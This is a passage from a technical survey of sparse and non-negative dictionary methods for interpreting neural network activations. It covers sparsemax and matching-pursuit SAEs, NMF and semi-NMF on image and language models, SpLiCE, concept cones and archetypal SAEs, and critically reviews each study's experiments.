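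Sparsemax accounts for most of the improvement. With all 49,152 atoms available, the four versions scored between 63.7% and 65.1%, so sparsemax mainly helped here by concentrating the information about a class in fewer atoms.

### Concepts that occur together

The earlier example of a sarcastic French text shows how much a fixed total can distort a code. Suppose French has a score of 0.5, sarcasm has a score of 0.2, and no other concept is present. Sparsemax gives them shares of 0.65 and 0.35. If the text is also about football, with a score of 1.4, the shares become 0.05 for French, 0 for sarcasm and 0.95 for football. ReLU would return 0.5 for French and 0.2 for sarcasm in both cases, because their scores have not changed.

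This makes coefficients hard to compare between inputs. A researcher who searches for sarcastic texts by the coefficient of the sarcasm atom would miss those that also have a stronger topic. The problem cannot appear in tests where the concepts are mutually exclusive.

Competition between features is useful because it can remove interference. In the pentagon of features from the start of the report, one active feature of strength 1 also produces scores of 0.31 on its neighbours. If the scores are doubled first, sparsemax removes these false signals. ReLU could remove them with a shift of −0.31, but this would also lower the coefficient of the real feature. But a low score can come from either interference or a weak concept that is present, and sparsemax treats both the same way.

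Hindupur and colleagues also defend the simplex with a theory of word vectors by Arora and colleagues, in which the vector for an ambiguous word is a weighted average of the vectors for its senses. This fits the simplex well, but a word usually has only one of its senses in any one sentence. For example, "lead" is usually either the metal or the verb. The theory therefore offers less support for averaging concepts that are present together.

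One compromise would be to give each group of alternative features its own simplex, so that a feature for French competes with one for German but not with one for football. This would require identifying the groups first.

### Improving the code with matching pursuit

Changing the constraint set does not cure the double counting, because the encoder still scores all the atoms at once. *Matching pursuit*, an older method from signal processing, chooses them one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, build it into an SAE called MP-SAE. Starting from the residual r = x − b, each step

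1. finds the atom with the largest inner product with r,
2. adds this inner product to the atom's coefficient, and
3. subtracts the atom's contribution from r.

For x = (2, 1) and the atoms a, b and c, with no offset, matching pursuit first picks c with a coefficient of 2.12, leaving the residual (0.5, −0.5). It then picks a with a coefficient of 0.5. This gives (2, 1.5), with an error of length 0.5. In the earlier example, TopK chose the same two atoms but rebuilt x as (3.5, 1.5), with an error of 1.58. Neither method finds the exact code (1, 0, 1.41). Matching pursuit misses it because it doesn't lower the coefficient of c after choosing a. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the chosen coefficients after every step, would find it.

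The coefficients are non-negative as long as some atom has a positive inner product with the residual. If the atoms surround the origin, as those of a large SAE probably do, such an atom exists for every non-zero residual.

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on images of handwritten digits. It reconstructed them better than four one-step SAEs at every sparsity level. It did so with about half as many weights, because its encoder reuses the decoder's atoms. Its dictionary contained more overlapping atoms than the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it combined for any one image overlapped less. The first atoms it selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes.

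*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests MP-SAE on an artificial hierarchy of 11 parent concepts, three of which have three children each. When concepts at the same level overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged the children with their parents, while MP-SAE recovered both levels. When the overlap was strong, MP-SAE also did worse. On activations from four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, it explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity. MP-SAE can also run for more steps than in training without increasing the error, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse if k changes.

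However, each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so a code with 50 atoms takes roughly 50 times as much encoder computation as a single pass. The choices are also greedy, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* cautions that they may be brittle under extreme noise and poorly suited to concepts without a hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a stronger search may find features that the network's own layers cannot access, and that concern applies here too.

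## Non-negative decompositions of real model activations

Researchers first applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to neural networks in image models, several years before they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). NMF usually uses tens or hundreds of atoms, while an SAE has tens of thousands, so a person can inspect every NMF atom. But a small dictionary may leave out most of what a model represents.

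### Image models

An image classifier computes an activation at each position of a coarse grid over its input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018) used NMF on these activations to sort neurons into groups. Each atom is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and its coefficients form a map of where in the image the group is active. The grouping was meant to make the interface small enough for a person to use, by showing half a dozen groups instead of a layer's hundreds of neurons.

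*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from single images to whole classes. It collects the images that a classifier assigns to a class, including the misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the model and not the labels. It then cuts the images into crops, averages each crop's activations over the grid, and factorizes the results. The classifiers use ReLU, so the activations are non-negative and NMF applies without preprocessing. For the class "chain saw", the atoms corresponded to the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. An earlier method, ACE, assigned each image segment to a single cluster, whereas an NMF code can give a crop several concepts. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the atoms fixed and finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares.

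CRAFT measures how much each atom matters to the classifier by varying the coefficients and estimating how much of the resulting variation in the class score involves that atom. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential atoms represented dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

Late layers tend to merge different concepts of the same class, so when an atom is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorizes their activations from an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict what a classifier will do on new images, and found a significant improvement in two of three scenarios. This is better evidence than a list of plausible names for the atoms, but the experiment tested the whole method and did not isolate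 the effect of non-negative coefficients.

### Semi-NMF on language-model neurons

For language models, whose neurons can take negative values, Shafran and colleagues use semi-NMF instead. They decompose the neurons of an MLP layer, whose output is a sum with one term per neuron:

Vx = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_d v_d.

Here x contains the values of the layer's d neurons for one token, and V is the layer's output matrix, with columns v₁, …, v_d. The model adds the layer's output to its *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer contributes.

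With the neuron values of n tokens as the columns of X, semi-NMF finds X ≈ DZ. Each atom dₖ is a weighted group of neurons, and the output matrix turns it into a direction in the residual stream, fₖ = Vdₖ. Because this step is linear, the same non-negative coefficients also rebuild the layer's output:

Vx ≈ z₁f₁ + … + zₘfₘ.

We therefore know both the neurons that form each atom and the direction in which it pushes the residual stream. An SAE trained on the layer's output gives the direction but not the neurons.

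Each round of fitting consists of four operations:

- update the atoms with the least-squares formula given earlier, adding a small constant to the diagonal of ZZᵀ to keep the inverse stable;
- update the codes with the multiplicative rule for semi-NMF;
- keep the 1% of each atom's entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero;
- rescale each atom and its coefficients in opposite directions, which leaves their product unchanged.

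For each atom, Shafran and colleagues keep 143 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 1%. For the smaller GPT-2, they keep 5%. This trimming makes the atoms sparse, but the method does not limit how many atoms are active on a token, whereas SAEs aim to keep that number small.

The fit starts from random values. In the tests described below, starting from clusters or a singular value decomposition instead gave similar average scores, and starting from clusters cut the average number of rounds from 3,325 to 1,484. The different starts may still have led to different atoms.

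### Detecting concepts

Shafran and colleagues fitted the atoms to 200 sentences, ten about each of 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences and later described each atom based on the passages where that atom's coefficient was highest.

To check a description, they generated five new sentences that fit it and five neutral ones. A sentence's similarity to the atom is the highest cosine similarity between the atom and the activation of any of its tokens. The detection score is

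log (average similarity of the fitting sentences / average similarity of the neutral sentences).

More than three quarters of the atoms had a positive score in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. On Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, these averages mean that typical fitting sentences were about 20, 2.2 and 1.6 times as similar to the atom as neutral ones. Semi-NMF scored about as well as, or better than, large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It also scored better than SAEs of its own size trained on the same 200 sentences. Results on GPT-2 Small were similar.

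The test compares directions and does not use the new sentences' coefficients, so it could also be applied to atoms from a signed factorization. Non-negativity affects the result only indirectly, by influencing which atoms are found and which passages GPT-4o-mini is given. One cannot tell how much of the result is due to the constraint without testing an otherwise identical signed factorization.

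### Steering

A second experiment tested whether adding an atom's direction makes a model write about the concept in the atom's description. Shafran and colleagues added the direction or its negation at seven strengths while the model continued the words "I think that". They set the strengths by how much the model's predictions changed, and sampled eight texts at each setting, or 112 per atom. GPT-4o-mini graded each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. An atom's final score is the harmonic mean of the two grades at its best setting.

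With 100 atoms per layer, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every tested layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. The scores were low in absolute terms. The next table gives the average scores for Llama, out of a maximum of 2, and shows how they depend on the trimming.

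| entries kept per atom | layer 0 | layer 8 | layer 16 | layer 23 | layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Keeping 1% of the entries worked best for steering at all five layers, while keeping 10% gave the highest average for detection at four of six layers. So some of the advantage in steering probably comes from making the atoms sparse, which is a separate choice from making the coefficients non-negative.

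A non-negative coefficient does not show whether an atom promotes or suppresses a concept. Taking the better of the two signs fairly measures how useful a direction is for control, but it hides which of these the atom does.

In later layers, the descriptions came from the vocabulary tokens that each direction raises or lowers most, so the test partly checks whether a direction promotes the words it is already known to promote. The researchers treated all methods this way, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but a high score is weak evidence that the atom's coefficient tracks the concept in ordinary text.

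### A hundred atoms against tens of thousands

The public SAEs in these experiments have tens of thousands of atoms per layer and cover general text. Shafran and colleagues sampled 100 atoms from each at random and compared them with 100 semi-NMF atoms fitted to 200 sentences about selected concepts. This compares the quality of a typical atom but doesn't measure how much of the model's activity each dictionary describes. An SAE with many narrow atoms could score worse even if it described far more of that activity.

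Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs with 100 atoms and found that weak sparsity settings gave dense atoms and strong ones gave dead atoms. They attribute this to the small dictionary and data set, which SAEs were not designed for. Detection scores usually rose as semi-NMF grew from 100 to 400 atoms, but they fell at layer 12 of Gemma. Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs at small scale and that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited.

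Removing knowledge from a model is a more demanding use of the atoms. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) erases 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from two models. Its semi-NMF method removes concept-related directions from the MLP weights. CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress SAE features, and RMU fine-tunes it to scramble its representations of the concept. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Good erasure means low accuracy on the concept and high accuracy on similar topics.

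| method | Gemma, concept | Gemma, similar topics | Llama, concept | Llama, similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semi-NMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 76.6 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 22.8 | 78.0 |

Here semi-NMF had no advantage over CRISP, the SAE-based method. On open-ended questions, semi-NMF did less damage to similar topics but also erased less. The two methods edit the models differently, so these differences may not come from the atoms.

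Suslik and colleagues mainly propose editing the token embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. Their factorization for this step allows coefficients of either sign and keeps only the largest 1% for each atom. Adding this edit to the semi-NMF method lowered accuracy on the concept to 37.7% for Gemma and 29.1% for Llama. After retraining on text about the concept, the edited Llama recovered to 35% accuracy, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods. Sparse signed coefficients were evidently good enough for this purpose.

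Other recent work differs more from semi-NMF. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) decomposes the weights of individual neurons, which requires no text. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes each activation by its region of activation space and its position within that region. *MAxBench* (2026) trained such a model with 9,000 regions, many more than the number of atoms in the semi-NMF experiments.

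### Merging atoms into broader ones

Shafran and colleagues also applied semi-NMF to the dictionary itself, approximating its atoms by D ≈ D₁Z₁, where D₁ has fewer columns than D and Z₁ is non-negative. Each fine atom is then approximately a weighted sum of coarser ones. In their main example, they went from 400 atoms to 200, 100 and 50, then adjusted all levels together by gradient descent. On sentences about units of time, GPT-2 Small's atoms for single weekdays merged into atoms for parts of the week, which merged into one for days in general. This is the reverse of *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one atom of a smaller SAE with several narrower ones.

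In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday atoms raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. The neurons exclusive to Monday thus promote "Monday" partly by suppressing "Tuesday". The atoms' effects on the model's output can therefore cancel even though their coefficients are non-negative.

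The method itself could produce such a hierarchy, since compressing 400 atoms into 50 forces some to merge. To rule this out, Shafran and colleagues compared the 50 tokens that a coarse atom promotes most with the top ten tokens for each of its fine atoms. The coarse atom's list contained 46% of the fine atoms' tokens on Llama and 37% on Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated atoms. They call this strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model.

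However, the control is too easy to beat. Least squares makes every coarse atom a weighted sum of fine atoms, and the fine atoms assigned to it generally have large weights. A sum of several directions tends to promote the tokens that each of them promotes, whether or not the model groups them. The fine atoms under one coarse atom also shared almost no top tokens, hardly more than unrelated atoms did. A better control would sum unrelated fine atoms and compare the tokens promoted by the sum with those promoted by the individual atoms.

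### Grouping the atoms of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's codes contain no negative numbers, so plain NMF applies to them even when it does not apply to the activations. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire applied NMF to SAE codes in a tool for painting with concepts. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes an SAE with 10,240 atoms, trained on a layer of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The layer divides an image into 256 patches, and hundreds of SAE atoms can be active across them.

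For each image, NMF factorizes the table of 256 patches by 10,240 coefficients into a few *factors*. Three to eight factors usually gave the most intuitive elements, such as "galloping horse" and "grassy field". If F contains the factors and y says how much of each a patch contains, then z ≈ Fy, and therefore

x ≈ Dz + b ≈ (DF)y + b.

The result is a small semi-NMF of the image's activations whose atoms, the columns of DF, must lie in the cone of the SAE's atoms.

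No single SAE atom represented a whole cat's head, but a factor that combined several atoms did. Painting with only the strongest of those atoms produced a different creature. Some SAE atoms mark positions, such as the borders of the image, and NMF often used entire factors for them, so Goodfire leaves those atoms out when fitting. The factors are specific to one image, and the evidence for them consists of examples.

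### Words as atoms

Learned atoms need names, and the names may be wrong. Starting from atoms that already have names avoids this problem. CLIP maps images and texts into the same space, so every word has a vector there. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) write an image's vector as a sparse non-negative sum of word vectors. Their dictionary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen from the most frequent in a large collection of image captions. They removed near-duplicates so that no two atoms have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

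Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together guarantee such a code:

1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's vectors depend on these concepts and not on other details, such as lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The vectors are linear in the amounts of the concepts.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same vector.

They do not claim that the conditions hold exactly. To test the third, they placed two images in opposite corners of a blank picture and approximated the combined picture's vector by a weighted sum of the two images' vectors. The weights were close to ½ each, as expected under linearity. The cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was about 0.76, so the best sum accounted for only 58% of the true vector's squared length. The similarity was 0.88 for pairs of texts. Part of the agreement may come from a direction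 that all CLIP vectors of the same kind (image or text) share.

The fourth condition clearly fails. Image vectors point in roughly similar directions, and so do text vectors, but the two groups lie in separate narrow cones. No non-negative sum of text vectors can get from one cone to the other. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, and rescales the results to length 1. With these vectors as x and the columns of D, it solves

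minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁ subject to z ≥ 0,

with λ chosen to leave 5 to 20 non-zero coefficients.

The alignment step has a side effect on the geometry. If gᵢ is the original vector of word i, μ is the average of these vectors and ℓᵢ is the length of gᵢ − μ, then dᵢ = (gᵢ − μ)/ℓᵢ and

ℓ₁d₁ + … + ℓₘdₘ = 0,

because deviations from an average add up to zero. The origin therefore lies inside the atoms' convex hull, and with 15,000 words in 512 dimensions their cone almost certainly fills the whole space. As explained earlier, no exact non-negative code is then unique, so the choice falls to the sparsity penalty.

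The sign constraint still has an effect when combined with the penalty. Bhalla and colleagues argue that negative coefficients rarely mean anything, since a concept like "tiger" has no opposite, and they report that even antonyms such as "day" and "night" are not opposite vectors in CLIP. When they allowed negative coefficients, the reconstruction improved marginally, but the chosen concepts matched human captions less well. However, their measure treats every concept with a non-zero coefficient as a description of the image, so a concept with a negative coefficient counts as an error even when it correctly indicates that the image lacks that concept.

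SpLiCE keeps much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, which CLIP does by comparing an image with texts such as "A photo of a dog". But it reconstructs CLIP's vectors poorly, often no better in cosine similarity than a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to CLIP storing details that are not semantic, contrary to their second condition. The vocabulary may also lack concepts that CLIP represents, which would fit the finding that adding the names of ImageNet's classes to the dictionary improved classification significantly. SpLiCE's accuracy is less surprising given that it represents an image as a sum of word vectors, which is well suited to a test that compares it with other texts.

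The codes are nonetheless useful for finding patterns in data. In the image dataset CIFAR100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and a manual check found at least 70 such images out of 600. Setting the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses in portraits from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

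Later work has produced longer explanations. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) decomposes image vectors with orthogonal matching pursuit and chooses the number of non-zero coefficients based on the reconstruction error. Its search starts at 650, more than 30 times the upper end of SpLiCE's range. That minimum was a design choice and the dictionary differs from SpLiCE's, but an explanation with 650 parts is hard for people to take in.

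### Comparing learned and human-chosen cones

People can also supply concepts through labels. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) scores an input on each concept in a human-chosen list and predicts the input's class from those scores alone. The score for concept i lies between 0 and 1 and is a function of wᵢ·x, where wᵢ is a learned direction in activation space.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that these scores, like SAE codes, are never negative. They assign each method a *concept cone*, the set of non-negative combinations of its concept directions, and propose that a good SAE's cone should contain the CBM's cone or come close to it. Since a cone contains every non-negative combination of its members, it is enough to check each wᵢ separately. They look for a sparse code αᵢ ≥ 0 that minimises

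‖wᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁,

and define the *coverage* as the sum of the ‖Dαᵢ‖² divided by the sum of the ‖wᵢ‖². A coverage near 1 means that the SAE's cone captures most of the human-chosen directions.

Further measures compare the two methods. Alignment is the average correlation between SAE atoms and their closest CBM concepts, computed both for their directions and for their activations across images. R² is the share of the variation in CBM scores that a linear function of the SAE codes can predict. An F1 score measures how well the atoms most active on an image correspond to the concepts most active on it.

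Rocchi and colleagues compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones whose weights were random. On ImageNet the results were:

| image model | coverage, trained | coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random SAEs had much higher coverage than the trained ones. Random atoms point in all directions, so the cone of a large enough set contains nearly every direction, including those chosen by humans, whereas training concentrates the atoms where the activations are. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage means little without the other measures, all of which favoured the trained SAEs. This is a serious problem for containment as a criterion, because a dictionary can satisfy it without being trained.

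The comparison also mixes SAE atoms, which reconstruct activations, with CBM directions, which detect concepts. The best detector for an atom need not resemble the atom. Suppose activations consist of the earlier atoms a = (1, 0) and c = (0.707, 0.707) in varying amounts. The direction w = (1, −1) has an inner product of 1 with a and 0 with c, so w·x gives exactly the amount of a. But w lies outside the cone of a and c, and its coverage is at most ½. A dictionary with the right atoms could therefore fail the test because the CBM had learned directions that cancel interference from other atoms.

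The ranking of trained SAEs depended on the measure. On a data set of bird photographs, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a coverage of 0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.14 to 0.25 for TopK. They also had higher alignment, so their high coverage is probably not just the effect seen in random dictionaries. But TopK had the higher F1 score on all three image models. No type of SAE had an F1 score above 0.13, even where R² exceeded 0.9. The SAE codes thus contained most of the information about the human-chosen concepts, but spread it over many atoms per concept. For TopK, larger dictionaries raised coverage and R² but lowered alignment. As a compromise, Rocchi and colleagues recommend about twice as many atoms as dimensions.

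## Atoms built from the data: archetypes

The atoms of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) can point anywhere, including in directions far from any activation, and they may differ between training runs. One possible remedy is to build every atom from activations, as in archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. The SAE version puts the simplex constraint on the atoms instead of the codes. Researchers dispute whether this makes the dictionary more stable.

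### Archetypal analysis

Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, describe each member of a data set as a mixture of a few pure types, or archetypes. Each archetype must in turn be a mixture of members of the data set. With the data vectors as the columns of X, the method minimises

‖X − DZ‖², with D = XW,

where every column of W and every column of Z lies on a simplex. The condition on the atoms is the one from convex NMF, but the codes must now sum to one as well.

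With two atoms, k-means can split the measurements 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}. Its atoms are the averages 0.5 and 3, and the squared error is 2.5. Archetypal analysis chooses 0 and 4 and has no error, because every measurement is a weighted average of the two. For example, 3 is a quarter of the first archetype plus three quarters of the second. k-means finds typical cases, whereas archetypal analysis finds what *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* calls "representative corners of the data". These corners are sensitive to outliers. If we add a measurement of 40, the best archetypes become 0 and 40, and the second has a weight of at most a tenth in each of the original five measurements.

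The methods differ in what they allow for the atoms and for the codes:

| method | atoms | codes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | averages of groups | a single 1 |
| NMF | any non-negative vectors | non-negative |
| convex NMF | weighted averages of data vectors | non-negative |
| archetypal analysis | weighted averages of data vectors | non-negative, summing to one |
| archetypal SAE | weighted averages of cluster centres | non-negative and sparse, from an encoder |

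Archetypes must lie within the convex hull of the data, whereas the atoms of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can lie outside it. This restriction is a drawback when the data contain no pure examples. In the earlier example, no activation contains more than 70% of any atom, so the activations form a hexagon inside the triangle whose corners are the true atoms. No archetype can reach those corners. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Via Archetypal Analysis* replaces the strict requirement with a trade-off between keeping the data close to the hull of the archetypes and keeping the archetypes close to the hull of the data. This usually gives a unique answer even without pure examples. Fitting archetypes is also a hard optimization problem, as Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*.

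### The archetypal SAE

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues apply the idea to image models. One pass through ImageNet produces over 250 million activations from DINOv2, so an atom that could mix all of them would need over 250 million weights. They therefore run k-means first and keep 32,000 cluster centres as the columns of a matrix C. The dictionary is

D = CW, with every column of W on the simplex.

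(They store vectors as rows, so they write WC.) Training leaves C fixed and adjusts W together with the encoder, which can be any type. At each step, the program replaces negative weights in W with zero and rescales each column to sum to one. With 3,840 atoms, W has 123 million entries, while an unconstrained dictionary with as many atoms for DINOv2's 768-entry activations has 2.9 million.

Nothing would be lost if C contained every corner of the data's convex hull, but finding the corners is infeasible in hundreds of dimensions. Fel and colleagues tried five ways of choosing C, including methods that look for outliers, and k-means worked best. The atoms are therefore mixtures of averages, which lie inside the hull and not at its corners. To compensate, the *relaxed archetypal SAE* adds a correction,

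D = CW + Λ,

in which no column of Λ is longer than a limit δ. This lets each atom move a short way out of the hull.

The codes only have to be non-negative, so without the correction the reconstructions lie in the cone of the data. Archetypes are therefore not pushed towards the corners as they are in archetypal analysis. There, an atom halfway between the origin and a corner can't reconstruct that corner, but here it can with a coefficient of 2. In this respect the method is closer to convex NMF with an encoder than to archetypal analysis.

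The constraint also weakens if the data are centered, because the hull then limits an atom's length but not its direction. The average of the activations is now the origin, so the hull contains the origin and a short enough vector in any direction in which the activations vary. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) average to zero. None of them lies in the direction of (1, −1), but their hull contains (0.1, −0.1), which a coefficient of 10 scales to (1, −1). The constraint may still affect training, because directions far from the data require short atoms and large coefficients.

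### Results on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 atoms, with about 200 active at a time. Their *stability* score is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from repeated runs, as in the earlier comparison of TopK and AbsTopK.

| method | variance explained | stability | distance from data | negative interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with l1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 | 40.0 |
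| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 | 135.7 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 | 243 |
| semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 | 0.005 |
| convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 | 0.012 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE reconstructs about as well as TopK and is as stable as the two factorizations, which reconstruct much worse. Fel and colleagues say that, as a first approximation, a stability near 0.5 means a new run keeps half the concepts and replaces the rest. But an average of 0.5 could also mean that almost every atom partly changed.

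Their theory doesn't explain the high stability. They prove that dictionaries from two runs on the same data differ by at most 2√m times the square root of the sum of the activations' squared lengths. Any two dictionaries with atoms in the hull meet this bound, even if they share no atoms, because no atom can be longer than the longest activation.

*Negative interference* measures how much active atoms cancel each other. For each pair of atoms, the metric sums zᵢzⱼ over all activations and multiplies the sum by −dᵢ·dⱼ. It then sets negative results to zero and combines the results for all pairs into one number. In the earlier code (3, 0, 1.41) over a, b and −c, the coefficients of a and −c multiply to 4.24 and the atoms' inner product is −0.71, so this pair contributes 3.

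The archetypal SAE scores about 11,000 times lower than TopK. This ratio is hard to interpret because the score grows with the square of the coefficients, so making them a hundred times smaller would lower it 10,000-fold. A single direction also accounts for 17% of the archetypal atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK, as calculated from the "stable rank" that Fel and colleagues report. If most archetypal atoms point the same way along that direction, few pairs can oppose each other. Even so, the cancellation that earlier sections showed to be possible in theory may be substantial in ordinary SAEs.

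The distance from data is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and the closest activation, averaged over the atoms. Fel and colleagues prefer a low value because an atom far from the data may not correspond to anything the model does. Under superposition, however, a true feature can be far from every activation. If an activation is the sum of 20 perpendicular features of equal strength, its cosine similarity with each is about 0.22.

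### Collages and classifiers

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the codes separate known objects. They made 12 sets of collages. Each collage showed four objects, such as gems or birds, from a pool of 9 to 20. Each SAE had as many atoms as the pool had objects. For every object, they chose the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the collage.

On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for TopK and 83.0% for semi-NMF. The results were similar on three other image models. If the four objects are always different, answering "absent" every time is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the other methods did little better than that on the larger pools. This is the best evidence that archetypal atoms help separate concepts, but the dictionaries had at most 20 atoms, so it doesn't test overcomplete ones.

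Another test compared the atoms with the weight vectors that a classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity on ResNet between a class's weight vector and its closest atom was 0.61 for the archetypal SAE and 0.31 for TopK. On ViT, the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, and the relaxed version with δ = 1, whose atoms can leave the hull, reached 0.50. Staying inside the hull therefore cannot fully explain the gains. Atoms that resemble detectors also score higher on this test, and as noted earlier, the best detector for a feature does not necessarily point in the feature's own direction.

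### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the archetypal SAE's stability comes from its initialisation. W starts as an identity matrix, so the first atoms are the cluster centres themselves. All runs used the same centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training, although the encoder weights and the order of the data varied. An ordinary SAE starts from different random atoms in each run, so the comparison gave the archetypal SAE a large advantage.

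They distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs with different starting points move closer together. Only stabilization suggests that the data determine the atoms. Fixing every random choice would make any SAE perfectly stable, but it would reveal nothing about the model.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung trained an ordinary TopK SAE initialized from the same cluster centres. They used DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, taken from Fel and colleagues' public example, and activations from a middle layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The distance in the table is one minus the average similarity of matched atoms.

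| SAE | distance, DINOv2 | variance explained, DINOv2 | distance, Pythia | variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better, especially on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the constraint in an archetypal SAE and got exactly the same numbers as for TopK with a shared start. They explain that the two models are then identical, so the matching numbers help check the code but aren't additional evidence.

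A further experiment tested stabilization on Pythia by giving each archetypal run random values of W and Λ. At the start, the average distance between an atom and its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.88. After 50 million tokens, it had fallen to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE and about 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs from random starts. The constraint seems to slow convergence, at least in this setting.

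This last result is less conclusive than the ablation, because a random mixture of many centered cluster centres may nearly cancel out, which would be a poor start for an archetypal SAE. A fairer test would run k-means with a different random seed for each training run, so that each dictionary began close to the data but at different points. The two Pythia experiments also disagree. With a shared start, the archetypal runs stayed at a distance of about zero for all 50 million tokens in one experiment, but the table shows them ending 0.170 apart in the other. The experiments used different texts, training lengths and distance measures, and the gap suggests that such details matter.

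Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. They had reported a similar trend after changing 5% or 10% of the data. That result would partly answer the objection if they computed new cluster centres for each version of the data, since the starting points would then differ slightly.

### Cosine similarity and the average activation

Brzozowski and Chung also question the use of cosine similarity. It compares directions from the origin, so a large average activation can make very different vectors look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

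The average similarity between two cluster centres was 0.298 on DINOv2 and 0.362 on Pythia before centering, and about zero afterwards. Atoms that stay close to the average activation would therefore look more stable than they are. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized each entry of the activations, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The published archetypal atoms share a common direction, which is consistent with uncentered data, but semi-NMF's unconstrained atoms also share a direction to a similar degree.

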